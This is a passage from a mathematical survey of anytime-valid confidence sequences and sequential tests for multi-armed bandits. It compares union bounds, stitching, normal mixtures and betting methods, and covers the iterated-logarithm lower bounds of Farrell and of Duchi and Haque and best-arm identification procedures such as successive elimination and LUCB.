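$$S_t\le\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}\,\psi(u_k)+\sqrt\varepsilon\,\psi(u_{k+1})\le(1+\sqrt\varepsilon)\,\psi((1+\varepsilon)t),$$

because uₖ ≤ t and uₖ₊₁ ≤ (1+ε)t. This is the stated bound. The published proof skips t = 1, but Hoeffding's bound for a single sample covers it, and the two sums have enough slack to absorb the extra error.

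The iterated logarithm comes from the checkpoint number. The permitted error at the kth checkpoint shrinks like a power of 1/k, so the logarithm of its reciprocal grows like ln k. Since the checkpoints grow geometrically, k is proportional to ln t, and ln k is ln ln t plus a constant.

That constant can be large. In the two-arm example, the lemma guarantees a stop after about 64,400 samples per arm with the best ε, which is about 0.02. This is fewer than the 88,500 for the 1/t² schedule but more than the plain union bound needs with a horizon of 100,000. Most of the loss comes from using a flat boundary within each block. A boundary that is right at the end of a block is too high at the start, so the blocks have to be short, and many are needed.

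Howard and colleagues use a sloping line in each block instead, aimed at the block's geometric middle. When blocks double in length, such a line is only 1.5% above the fixed-time bound at either end. They give the block numbered k = 0, 1, 2, … an error proportional to 1/(k+1)^1.4, and after smoothing the pieces they get

$$|\hat\mu_t-\mu|\le1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t)+0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{t}}\quad\text{for all }t\ge1$$

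with probability at least 1 − δ. The one-sided version has 5.2 where this has 10.4, since a two-sided bound must split δ between two directions. Howard and colleagues printed 5.2 in the two-sided formula in the 2021 journal version, and their current text has the corrected constant.

With δ/2 = 0.025 for each arm, the radius falls to 0.025 at about 31,200 samples, less than half the number the earlier lemma requires. Howard and colleagues compare published bounds by writing each one as A√(t(ln ln(Bt) + C)) with a one-sided error of 0.025. With A set to 1.7, the constant C is 10.97 for the lemma above, 4.43 for a bound by Kaufmann and colleagues, and 3.78 for their own. It is 4.52 for Darling and Robbins's 1967 bound, although the rescaling that makes that bound comparable is partly heuristic. B also varies, but it has little effect inside two logarithms.

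Stitching remains in use where the samples themselves are unusual. Luong, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback*, study a learner who never sees a reward, only a yes or no to a question such as whether it exceeds a threshold. They give the jth doubling block a share of the error proportional to 1/j², so their logarithm is

$$\ln\frac{\pi^2(1+\lfloor\log_2n\rfloor)^2}{3\delta}$$

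after n samples. This is the same schedule that was so expensive when applied to single rounds. Applied to blocks, it contributes 2 ln ln n where it used to contribute 2 ln n.

### Mixtures: averaging over all the lines

Stitching assigns each λ to its own block and adds up the error probabilities. The method of mixtures averages over λ first and uses Ville's inequality once. This is like the gambler dividing the initial stake among many accounts, one for each λ. No account grows on average, so the total doesn't either and is again a supermartingale that starts at 1.

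A convenient way to divide the stake is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, where ρ > 0 is a number the experimenter picks beforehand. Completing the square in the exponent gives the total in closed form:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{\lambda S_t-\lambda^2t/2}\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{2\pi}}\,e^{-\rho\lambda^2/2}\,d\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{t+\rho}}\;\exp\left(\frac{S_t^2}{2(t+\rho)}\right).$$

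By Ville's inequality, this stays below 1/δ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and solving for Sₜ gives

$$|S_t|<\sqrt{(t+\rho)\ln\frac{t+\rho}{\delta^2\rho}}\quad\text{for all }t .$$

This agrees with the two-sided normal mixture boundary of Howard and colleagues. They trace the boundary to a 1970 paper by Herbert Robbins, and the idea of mixing to Ville, who averaged over a beta distribution to test coin tosses.

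Two features of the formula matter for the sample size. It covers both directions at once, because the average includes negative values of λ, so there is no need to halve δ. And the horizon term has shrunk. For t much larger than ρ, the squared radius is about

$$\frac2t\left(\ln\frac1\delta+\frac12\ln\frac t\rho\right),$$

so the bound grows with ln t, like the union bound, but with half the coefficient and with t measured in units of ρ.

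The radius reaches 0.025 at about 28,200 samples per arm if ρ = 1. If ρ = 3,000, it does so at about 17,400, only 24% more than the 14,000 for one planned look. The earlier calculation gave a sample size of 3,200 L, where the logarithm L was 4.4 for one planned look and 15.9 for the union bound over 100,000 rounds. The mixture with ρ = 3,000 corresponds to L = 5.4.

Howard and colleagues show that the probability of ever crossing a boundary of this kind is exactly δ for Brownian motion and comes arbitrarily close to δ for some sub-Gaussian sums. In general, therefore, the boundary can be lowered at some sample sizes only by raising it at others if the guarantee is to hold. The parameter ρ controls this tradeoff.

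The best ρ for a given sample size m solves

$$\frac m\rho=\ln\frac{m+\rho}{\delta^2\rho} .$$

For δ = 0.025, the best ρ for a sample size m is about m/9.75. The choice ρ = 1 is therefore best at about 10 samples, too few to detect a gap of 0.1, and ρ = 3,000 is best at about 29,000. The ideal value for this gap, near 1,760, would guarantee a stop at 17,200 samples, and the rough choice of 3,000 needs barely 1% more. Howard and colleagues also find that a rough choice is good enough for δ = 0.05. Their boundary is about 3.0 times the square root of the sample size at the size m it is tuned for, and only about 3.6 times the square root at 100m. Since the boundary deteriorates more slowly above m than below it, they advise choosing m on the low side.

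The experimenter has to fix ρ before seeing the data and keep it. Choosing the best ρ separately for each t would make the boundary a constant times √t, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum eventually crosses any such curve. The proof fails because the mixture changes at each round. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) points out that Ville's inequality needs a single supermartingale running through time, which mixtures that are each valid at one time do not supply.

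### Why √(t log t) can beat √(t log log t)

In the example, the normal mixture with ρ = 1, which is not tuned to the problem, needs fewer samples than the stitched bound. This is so even though the stitched boundary grows like √(t log log t), the slowest rate that the law of the iterated logarithm allows, while the mixture's grows like √(t log t).

At about 30,000 samples, the stitched bound is in its fifteenth doubling block. Giving that block its share of the error adds about 5.0 to L, of which 1.1 comes from making the infinitely many shares add up to δ. The mixture adds ½ ln(28,200), or about 5.1. These additions are nearly equal, so the mixture is narrower mainly because it doesn't need the extra ln 2 for a second direction. With ρ = 1, it is narrower than the stitched bound from the second sample to about 315,000 samples per arm. With ρ = 3,000, it is narrower from about 2,200 samples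 to about 4.5 billion.

The second comparison is a little unfair to the stitched bound, because an experimenter can tune that bound too. Howard and colleagues' general formula has a parameter m, the sample size at which the blocks begin, and the boundary is flat before that. The table gives the number of samples per arm that guarantees a stop, with δ = 0.05, for three gaps.

| Intervals | Gap 0.5 | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.01 |
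|---|---|---|---|
| One planned look | 560 | 14,000 | 1.40 million |
| Union bound, 1/t² schedule | 2,640 | 88,500 | 12.0 million |
| Jamieson and colleagues' lemma, ε = 0.02 | 2,520 | 64,400 | 6.59 million |
| Stitched, blocks from m = 1 | 1,180 | 31,200 | 3.28 million |
| Stitched, blocks from m = 10,000 | 2,700 | 21,600 | 2.84 million |
| Normal mixture, ρ = 1 | 910 | 28,200 | 3.60 million |
| Normal mixture, ρ = 3,000 | 1,500 | 17,400 | 2.24 million |

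Tuning accounts for much of the difference between 31,200 and 17,400, since starting the blocks at 10,000 already reduces the stitched bound's requirement to 21,600. The tuned mixture still needs fewer samples at all three gaps. The stitched bound's slower growth rate begins to show only at a gap of 0.01, and only against the untuned mixture. An experimenter who wrongly expects a small gap and sets ρ = 3,000 needs 1,500 samples per arm if the gap is 0.5, compared with 910 for ρ = 1. This is an increase of about 65%, but only 590 samples per arm.

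For this reason, Howard and colleagues recommend against the stitched bound unless a simple formula is vital, and they consider mixtures such as the normal one a good compromise. In their comparison of tuned boundaries, the normal mixture stays below those with the iterated-logarithm rate over about three orders of magnitude in the sample size. Few experiments span a wider range. Many online experiments run for at least a week, to average out differences between weekdays, and very few last more than 100 weeks.

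The log log rate doesn't require stitching. Howard and colleagues also construct mixtures that put much more weight on very small values of λ, which correspond to lines aimed at very large samples. The resulting bounds grow like √(t log log t) but have to be computed numerically. One of them stays within a factor of two of the usual fixed-time normal interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size. Stitching approximates such a mixture by keeping only the largest term of the weighted sum at each moment, which leaves a set of lines that each apply over their own stretch of time.

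### Looking only when the sample has doubled

An experimenter can avoid most of this machinery by checking the data less often, for example only after 1, 2, 4, 8, … samples per arm. That makes 17 checks up to 100,000 samples per arm, so the ordinary union bound with Hoeffding's fixed-time bound gives L = ln(4 · 17/0.05) = 7.2. The intervals are then narrow enough after 23,100 samples, fewer than the untuned stitched bound needs.

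The looks fall at 16,384 and 32,768 samples, with none at 23,100, so the guaranteed stop comes at 32,768. If the intervals become narrow enough at some size N, the next look comes before 2N, so the delay can be up to 100%. If N is equally likely to fall anywhere between two looks on a logarithmic scale, the sample size at stopping is N/ln 2 on average, a delay of 44%.

When each look comes at twice the sample count of the last, a narrow miss at one look can double the guaranteed sample count. Without a fixed horizon, the experimenter might give the jth look a share of the error proportional to 1/j². The sixteenth look comes at 32,768 samples, but at its share of the error the two-arm example needs 33,400. That look is 2% short, so the guaranteed sample count rises to 65,536, where the next look occurs.

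Spacing the looks closer together reduces this delay. If each sample size is a quarter larger than the last, there are 52 looks up to 100,000 and the requirement rises to 26,700 samples, but the average delay falls to 12%. The average total is then about 29,900 samples, compared with 33,300 for doubling. Much smaller steps don't help, because the extra looks add more samples to the requirement than the shorter delay saves.

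Jamieson and colleagues call the doubling trick wasteful and design their procedure to avoid it. The trick is simple, though, and when results arrive in large batches anyway, the delay between looks may not require extra samples. An experimenter benefits only by using the narrower intervals that fewer looks allow. Karakas and colleagues space their looks widely but use a bound that covers every sample size, so they accept the delay without getting narrower intervals.

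The union bound over a few looks is still somewhat loose, because results at successive doublings are correlated. Clinical statisticians have long used group-sequential methods, which plan the looks in advance and set the thresholds from the joint distribution of the results at those looks. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that these methods give tighter intervals than their own, but add that they rely on exact distributions or large-sample approximations and do not allow continuous monitoring.

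In a bandit experiment, the schedule has to be defined by each arm's own sample count, which depends on the data. On this basis, Luong and colleagues distinguish procedures that run in phases from those that choose the next arm after every sample. Phased procedures can use fixed-time estimates at checkpoints set in advance, as long as they control the errors jointly, while the others need a confidence sequence.

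### Betting on bounded rewards

All the bounds so far use only the scale of the noise. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, that scale is at most 1/2, which is accurate for a fair coin but far too large for an arm that pays 1 in every hundred tries. Betting-based confidence sequences adapt to such arms by taking the gambler literally. For each candidate value m of the mean, imagine a gambler who bets against it and whose money after t rewards is

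$$W_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i\,(X_i-m)\bigr).$$

The gambler may use the rewards seen so far to choose each stake λᵢ, but each stake must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m so that the money never becomes negative. If m is the true mean, every factor has expected value 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence set at time t consists of all m for which Wₜ(m) is still below 1/δ. No union bound over the candidates is needed, because the set excludes the true mean only if the gambler betting against it has reached 1/δ.

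Suppose the first 100 rewards are all 0, and each gambler has always bet half the permitted maximum on rewards below m. At δ = 0.05, the gamblers have ruled out every mean above 0.057. Hoeffding's one-sided bound, which is valid only for a single look at the data after those 100 rewards, rules out means above 0.122.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this approach in a 2023 paper. *Positive Semidefinite Matrix Supermartingales* (2024) lists it among recent methods that rest on Ville's inequality. Howard and colleagues had earlier built a related bound whose width depends on the observed squared deviations. They tested it in 1,000 simulations of 100,000 draws each. For a fair coin, their bound was only slightly wider than a range-based normal mixture. For an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.01, the range-based mixture was far too wide, while their bound was nearly as narrow as one designed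 for yes-or-no outcomes. Plugging an estimated variance into the normal mixture gave intervals so narrow that they missed the true mean too often.

An arm that pays 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise has variance 0.0099, while the largest variance possible for rewards between 0 and 1 is 0.25. In large samples, a variance-adaptive bound can therefore need up to 25 times fewer observations than one based only on the range. This reduces the factor multiplying the logarithm but doesn't remove the horizon T inside it.

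## How small can the extra cost be made?

A mixture tuned to roughly the right gap needs only 24% more samples than a test with one planned look, but no choice of parameter works that well for every gap. When the experimenter knows nothing in advance about the gap or the stopping time, the extra term in the logarithm can shrink from log T to log log T at best.

### The law of the iterated logarithm

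Let Sₜ again be the sum of the deviations X − μ over the first t samples, and suppose that the noise has variance 1. The law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin first stated in 1924, says that with probability one

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{S_t}{\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t}}=1,\qquad\liminf_{t\to\infty}\frac{S_t}{\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t}}=-1 .$$

So the sum rises above 0.99√(2t ln ln t) infinitely often, but above 1.01√(2t ln ln t) only finitely often.

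Since √(2 ln ln t) eventually exceeds any constant c, intervals of radius c/√t are certain to miss μ at some point, and a larger c only delays the miss. For the 95% Hoeffding radius, c is 2.72, which √(2 ln ln t) reaches only when ln t = 40, at about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ samples. The first miss can come much earlier, because the law of the iterated logarithm describes only long-run behavior.

A rough argument explains the double logarithm. Suppose we compute Sₜ/√t after 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 samples and so on. At each point, 99% of the data are new since the previous one, so neighbouring values have a correlation of only 0.1 and behave almost like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest of k independent draws is about √(2 ln k). By round t there have been about ln t/ln 100 draws, so the largest is about √(2 ln ln t).

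The law of the iterated logarithm also limits how much existing methods can be improved. The stitched bound of Howard and colleagues has a leading constant of 1.7, compared with √2 in the law, so its radius is about 20% above the limit in very large samples.

### Farrell's theorem

An experimenter who only wants to know which arm is better might not need intervals at all, and a cleverer stopping rule might avoid the extra term. In 1964, Farrell, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests*, ruled this out. Suppose the samples are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean Δ, which is not zero, and the task is to decide whether Δ is positive or negative. Let τ be the number of samples the test takes. If the test errs with probability at most δ for every Δ, where δ is below 1/2, then

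$$\limsup_{\Delta\to0}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\Delta[\tau]}{\Delta^{-2}\ln\ln\Delta^{-2}}\ge 2-4\delta .$$

Jamieson and colleagues state the theorem in this form and extend it to two arms by supposing that the experimenter knows one arm's mean. The experimenter then only has to find out whether the other arm's mean is higher or lower, which is Farrell's problem. Knowing one mean can't make the task harder, so the bound also holds when both are unknown.

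The proof starts from the form of the best tests, which sample until the sum of the samples crosses one of two boundaries, −Bₜ or Bₜ. The boundary crossed determines the answer.

Now suppose the mean is exactly zero. Neither answer is right in this case, but the test's behaviour here limits how it can behave at other means. For any n, the probability of stopping by round n with the answer "positive" varies continuously with the mean. It is at most δ for every negative mean, so it is also at most δ at zero. The same holds for the answer "negative". Therefore, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the test never stops when the mean is zero. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum with mean zero can stay between the boundaries forever only if Bₜ is, in the long run, at least about √(2t ln ln t).

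If the mean is slightly positive, the sum also has a drift of Δt. With probability close to 1 − 2δ or more, the noise alone doesn't carry the sum across a boundary, and the test has to wait for the drift to do so. Setting Δt equal to √(2t ln ln t) and solving for t gives

$$t\approx\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\ln\frac{1}{\Delta^2} .$$

Multiplying by 1 − 2δ gives the constant 2 − 4δ.

Jamieson and colleagues also give a short proof of a weaker result, that the limit is positive. They assume the boundaries exceed the iterated-logarithm curve by a factor of 1 + ε. Up to a time proportional to ε²Δ⁻² ln ln Δ⁻², the drift accounts for at most half of this gap. The test is still running at that time with some fixed positive probability, so its expected length is at least of that order.

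The theorem concerns the limit superior, so a test can need fewer samples at a few chosen gaps, but it must need about this many at some gaps arbitrarily close to zero. Cheng (1980), in *Asymptotic Expected Inferior Sample Size of a Sequential Test Involving Two Populations*, gave a procedure for comparing two normal populations and showed that its expected number of samples from the inferior population is optimal in Farrell's sense.

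Farrell worked with one-parameter exponential families, a class that includes normal distributions with known variance and yes-or-no outcomes. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) derived lower bounds on stopping times for much more general hypotheses and constructed tests that attain these bounds in several non-parametric problems.

### A proof from ever harder questions

Farrell's argument depends on knowing what an optimal test looks like. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, give a proof that works without this knowledge. They turn one estimation problem into an infinite sequence of yes-or-no questions, each harder than the last.

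Their construction hides an infinite string of binary digits v₁, v₂, … in the unknown mean:

$$\theta(v)=2\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}v_i\,3^{-i} .$$

The first digit places the mean in the left or right third of the interval from 0 to 1. The second digit does the same within that third, and so on, so no mean lies in a middle third. Two means that differ in any of their first k digits are therefore at least 3⁻ᵏ apart. Once the radius of a confidence sequence falls below 3⁻ᵏ/2, the estimate determines the first k digits. Let nₖ be the number of samples at which this happens. If the confidence sequence is valid, all the digits determined this way are correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

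To find digit k when the earlier ones are known, the experimenter has to tell apart means that are at most 3¹⁻ᵏ from each other. For normal noise with variance 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples distinguish two distributions, is half the squared distance between the means. It is therefore at most Dₖ = 9¹⁻ᵏ/2 per sample. A standard inequality then shows that, averaged over the possible values of the remaining digits, the chance of getting digit k wrong is at least

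$$\frac14\exp\left(-\frac{n_kD_k}{1-\delta}\right),$$

where the factor 1 − δ allows for conditioning on correct answers to the earlier questions.

The guarantee leaves little room for such errors. For any string of digits, the conditional error probabilities of all the questions can add up to at most δ/(1 − δ). The exponentials must therefore have a finite sum. The harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so infinitely many of the exponentials must be smaller than 1/k, and for those k

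$$n_k>\frac{(1-\delta)\ln k}{D_k} .$$

With a radius proportional to 1/√t, nₖ would grow like 9ᵏ, but nₖ has to grow like 9ᵏ ln k infinitely often. Since k is roughly proportional to ln nₖ, the factor ln k is about ln ln nₖ, so the radius must be at least a constant times √(ln ln t/t) at infinitely many t. The same series appears when stitching is used to construct a valid radius, because the error shares of the blocks have to shrink slightly faster than 1/k for their sum to be finite.

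Duchi and Haque show separately that the radius must be at least of order √(log(1/δ)/t) at every t. Together, the two results match the best upper bounds up to constant factors. They use the doubling trick to show that their bound is attainable, though they don't recommend the method in practice.

The proof needs only that the divergence between nearby distributions grows with the square of the distance between their parameters, which holds in most regular models. Duchi and Haque apply the proof to logistic regression and to the centre of a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The log log term therefore isn't specific to sample means or normal noise.

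### When the cost is zero

These lower bounds apply when the experimenter knows nothing about the gap and uses the data to decide when to stop. If the experimenter instead plans one sample size and aims a straight-line boundary at it, checking the data every round doesn't widen the bound at that sample size.

A known lower bound on the gap also removes the term. In Farrell's problem, suppose that |Δ| is at least some known Δ₀. Let Zₜ be the sum of the samples themselves, and stop when Zₜ leaves the range from −b to b, where

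$$b=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\Delta_0} .$$

If the mean is positive, exp(−2ΔZₜ) is a supermartingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the sum ever reaches −b is at most exp(−2Δb) ≤ δ. The sum drifts to the other boundary in about b/Δ rounds. If Δ₀ equals the actual gap and δ = 0.05, the rule takes about 1.5/Δ² samples on average. Farrell's expression, (2 − 4δ)Δ⁻² ln ln Δ⁻², equals 2.7/Δ² at a gap of 0.1, 4.0/Δ² at 0.01 and 6.0/Δ² at 10⁻⁶. The theorem concerns the limit, so these values are only indicative, but they suggest that not knowing the gap multiplies the sample size by a small factor even when the gap is tiny.

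Setting Δ₀ too low can add more samples than the log log term does. If the actual gap is ten times Δ₀, the flat boundary needs ten times as many samples as it would with the right Δ₀. To do well at every gap between Δ₀ and 1, an experimenter can use one sloping line for each doubling of the gap and divide the error probability among the lines. This adds an iterated logarithm, ln log₂(1/Δ₀), to the logarithm. The known lower bound on the gap caps this term, at about 2.3 for Δ₀ = 0.001.

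A fixed-time bound also suffices, without being widened, if the sample size is random but independent of the data, for example when an experiment ends because a sensor's battery runs out. The bound holds at each possible sample size, so it also holds at the one that occurs. *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes* (Lau and Scarlett, 2026) analyzes this case for a learner who sees only one bit per sample, such as whether a customer accepted a price. Its procedure runs in rounds, halving the target error each time, until the samples run out.

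If the learner may stop because successive estimates look stable or because an estimate has crossed a decision threshold, the estimates from every round must be accurate. Lau and Scarlett give round j a share of the allowed error probability proportional to 1/j², which leaves a log log factor in the final accuracy. If the budget doesn't depend on the data, every round can use the same error probability, and the factor disappears. The accuracy is then within a constant factor of what the learner could have achieved knowing the budget from the start, because rounds grow so quickly that the last completed one accounts for most of the samples. Lau and Scarlett don't claim that the log log factor is unavoidable when stopping depends on the data.

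### Free at one horizon but not at all of them

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, argue that looking early need not reduce a test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. In their example, the data are normal with variance 1 and a true mean of 0.3, and there are up to 100 observations. The usual one-sided test of mean zero at the 5% level, run once at the end, detects the effect with probability 91%. A standard sequential test, which rejects as soon as the data are 20 times as likely under a mean of 0.3 as under a mean of zero, detects it within the same 100 observations with probability 79%. If the mean has to be learned from the data, the sequential test's power falls to 47%.

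Their alternative works backwards from the planned test. After n observations, the experimenter reports the probability that the planned test will eventually reject, given the data so far and assuming that the true mean is zero. For normal data this is

$$\phi_n=\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-1.645\sqrt N}{\sqrt{N-n}}\right),$$

where N is the planned sample size and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Under the null hypothesis φₙ is a martingale that starts at 5%, so its expected value is 5% at every stopping time. At round N it becomes 1 or 0, exactly as the planned test would decide. The experimenter loses no power at N by watching.

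But before round N, the outcome almost always lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the first 50 observations average exactly 0.3, φ₅₀ is 0.42, which is neither a rejection nor an acceptance. Koning and van Meer show that an experimenter who stops there may use 42% as the significance level of a new test on new data, and the whole procedure still has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. They also note that other procedures can have more power at earlier or later times. Their result does not contradict Farrell's theorem, because Farrell's tests must eventually detect every effect, however small, and a test planned for one N has little chance of detecting a very small effect.

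Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, studies measures of evidence that have to be good at every horizon. An e-process is a sequence of nonnegative numbers E₀, E₁, …, each computed from the data so far, whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time and under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The gambler's money in Ville's inequality is an example. An experimenter may reject the null hypothesis when the e-process reaches 1/δ. A common measure of its power at time t is the expected value of log Eₜ when the alternative is true. The regret at time t is the gap between this value and the best value possible for that t alone.

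When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, one e-process has zero regret at every horizon. Corenflos considers a null hypothesis with many distributions: normal data with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Under the alternative, the variance is a smaller number s² and the mean is again unknown. Over all horizons up to T, the smallest achievable regret, in the worst case over the mean, is

$$\kappa+\bigl(1-s^2+o(1)\bigr)\ln\ln T,\qquad\kappa=\frac{s^2-1-\ln s^2}{2} .$$

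Not knowing the mean adds the constant κ at a single horizon, and doing well at all horizons up to T adds the growing term.

The growth comes from the way the data estimate their own centre. For any true mean θ,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}(X_i-\bar X_t)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(X_i-\theta)^2-t(\bar X_t-\theta)^2 .$$

The best evidence at a fixed horizon uses the left-hand side, the spread around the sample mean. When the sample mean is far from θ by chance, this spread shrinks, and the data look more like data with a smaller variance. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the last term keeps returning to values near 2 ln ln t. Stopping at such a moment therefore raises the expected evidence above 1, by a factor that grows roughly like (ln T)^(1−s²), so a valid e-process must be smaller by that factor somewhere. If the alternative has a larger variance than the null, a sample mean far from θ weakens the evidence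 instead, and the regret stays bounded.

The two results are compatible because Koning and van Meer match the best test at one planned horizon. Corenflos shows that an e-process can also match the best e-process value at any single horizon, and that regret arises only when one e-process has to come close to the best value at all horizons. Averaging the best values for all horizons up to T would give a regret of up to ln(T + 1), the counterpart of a union bound over rounds.

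Even the term that grows with T is small in practice, since ln ln T stays below 4 for any T up to 10²³. For s = 0.5 and T = 100,000, Corenflos calculates that the extra regret is below 1.1, which is less than the expected log-evidence from four observations. An experimenter who only needs to decide whether to reject can avoid this extra regret by rejecting when the uncorrected evidence reaches 1/δ. This test keeps its error probability of δ because its stopping rule depends only on the deviations from the sample mean. The correction matters when someone wants to stop at an arbitrary moment and combine the evidence with later data.

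### Averages that discount old data

The log log rate depends on a running average settling down as data accumulate. When the quantity being estimated drifts, experimenters often use discounted least squares, which gives a sample that is a rounds old the weight γᵃ for some γ slightly below 1. In the simplest case, with normal noise ηₜ of variance 1, the noise in the weighted sum is

$$D_t=\gamma D_{t-1}+\eta_t .$$

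The discounted sum's variance levels off at 1/(1 − γ²) because new noise replaces the old. In 2019, Russac, Vernade and Cappé published a bound for such sums and claimed that it held at all rounds with a radius that never exceeds a fixed size. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* shows that in this example the sum eventually exceeds that radius with probability one, and that any valid radius must reach the order of √log(T/δ) by round T.

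The proof takes a few lines. If |Dₜ| stays at or below some level C through round T, then each new noise term satisfies

$$|\eta_t|=|D_t-\gamma D_{t-1}|\le(1+\gamma)C .$$

The T noise terms are independent, so they all stay in this range with probability at least 1 − δ only if each falls outside it with probability at most of order δ/T. For normal noise, this requires (1 + γ)C to be of order √log(T/δ).

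This settles the order of the radius but gives only a weak bound on its size when γ is close to 1. For γ = 0.99, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, it shows only that C is at least 2.5, while the standard deviation of Dₜ is about 7.1. Counting nearly independent values gives a better estimate. The correlation between two values of Dₜ falls to 0.01 after about 460 rounds, so 100,000 rounds contain about 217 values that are almost independent. For all of them to stay within the radius with probability 95%, it must be about 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a single value. A union bound over all 100,000 rounds, using exact normal probabilities, gives 5.0. For an ordinary running average, the correlation falls to 0.01 only when the sample has grown 10,000-fold, so 100,000 rounds contain only two such values.

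With discounting, the number of effectively independent errors therefore grows in proportion to T, rather than like log T as it does with a running average. The union bound is nearly exact for independent errors, as it was for separate arms, so a sharper analysis could narrow the confidence bounds only slightly.

For a known horizon T, the valid correction is therefore to replace δ with δ/T at each round. When the horizon is unknown, *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* uses δ/(2t(1 + ln t)²) at round t, which gives a radius of the same order. That paper lists seven later papers that relied on the false bound, including one that credited the bound with replacing log(T/δ) by log(1/δ). If only the radius needs to change, the correction restores the log(T/δ) factor and leaves the rest of the performance guarantee unchanged.

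## What does the factor cost when searching for the best arm?

With two arms, the horizon term multiplies a single 1/Δ². With K arms there are K − 1 gaps, and a good procedure soon stops sampling the clearly inferior arms. Number the arms so that arm 1 is the best, write Δᵢ for the gap of arm i, and let

$$H=\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that a δ-correct procedure needs on the order of H log(1/δ) samples. Search procedures differ in what else appears in the logarithm, and in whether the logarithm depends on each arm's own gap or on all the gaps together. Most of the papers assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the noise has scale at most 1/2 and sample sizes are a quarter of those for noise of scale 1.

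### Successive elimination

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, analyze successive elimination, which they had introduced in 2002. All K arms start out active. In round t the procedure samples every active arm once and computes

$$\alpha_t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(cKt^2/\delta)}{t}},$$

where c is a constant above 4. It then drops every arm whose sample mean is at least 2αₜ below the highest one, and it stops when one arm remains.

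By Hoeffding's bound and the union bound, all the sample means stay within αₜ of the true means at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The best arm then always survives, because its sample mean can't fall 2αₜ behind another. An inferior arm i is gone by the time 4αₜ ≤ Δᵢ. Solving for t as in the two-arm case and adding up over the arms gives a total of order

$$\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1{\Delta_i^2}\ln\frac{K\Delta_i^{-2}}{\delta}.$$

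The union bound over arms contributes ln K, and the union bound over rounds contributes ln Δᵢ⁻². Even-Dar and colleagues also study an easier problem, in which the experimenter knows the list of means but not which arm has which. In that problem, (8/Δᵢ²) ln(2K/δ) samples of arm i are enough, so the ln Δᵢ⁻² term disappears.

The radius αₜ is wider than the proof requires. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound holds with 2t instead of t in the denominator, and using 2t would roughly halve the number of samples.

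### LUCB

The guarantee for successive elimination does not cover the runs on which it goes wrong. If the procedure drops the best arm early, it may have to separate two inferior arms with almost equal means, which can take a very long time. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012) avoid this in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* with LUCB, which never drops an arm for good. In each round, LUCB samples the arm with the highest sample mean and, among the others, the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when the first arm's lower bound is above the second arm's upper bound.

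After u samples of an arm, at round t, the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2u}\ln\frac{5Kt^4}{4\delta}} .$$

The fourth power comes from a union bound over both u and t. For correctness a union bound over u would do, as the argument with pre-filled tapes shows. But including t makes misleading intervals rarer as the experiment goes on. Beyond a certain length, the probability that LUCB is still running after T rounds is at most 4δ/T². This yields a bound on the expected number of samples, including runs that end in a wrong answer:

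$$\mathbb E[\tau]\le 292\,H'\ln\frac{H'}{\delta}+16,\qquad H'=H+\frac1{\Delta_2^2}.$$

The disadvantage is that t counts all rounds, so every arm's interval widens with the length of the whole experiment. Even an arm with a gap of 0.5 gets a factor logarithmic in the total difficulty, and a single arm close to the best can make that difficulty large.

Jamieson and Nowak put an iterated-logarithm radius, which depends only on the arm's own sample count, into both procedures. Both then need a number of samples of order

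$$\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1{\Delta_i^2}\ln\frac{K\ln\Delta_i^{-2}}{\delta}$$

with high probability. Their proof for LUCB is short. Take the midpoint between the two highest means. While the intervals are valid and LUCB hasn't stopped, at least one of the two arms it samples has an interval that still reaches across the midpoint to the wrong side. An arm's interval no longer does so once its radius is below Δᵢ/4, so each arm can prolong the experiment for only a limited number of rounds. What remains above the lower bound is an iterated logarithm and a ln K.

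### Removing the logarithm of the number of arms

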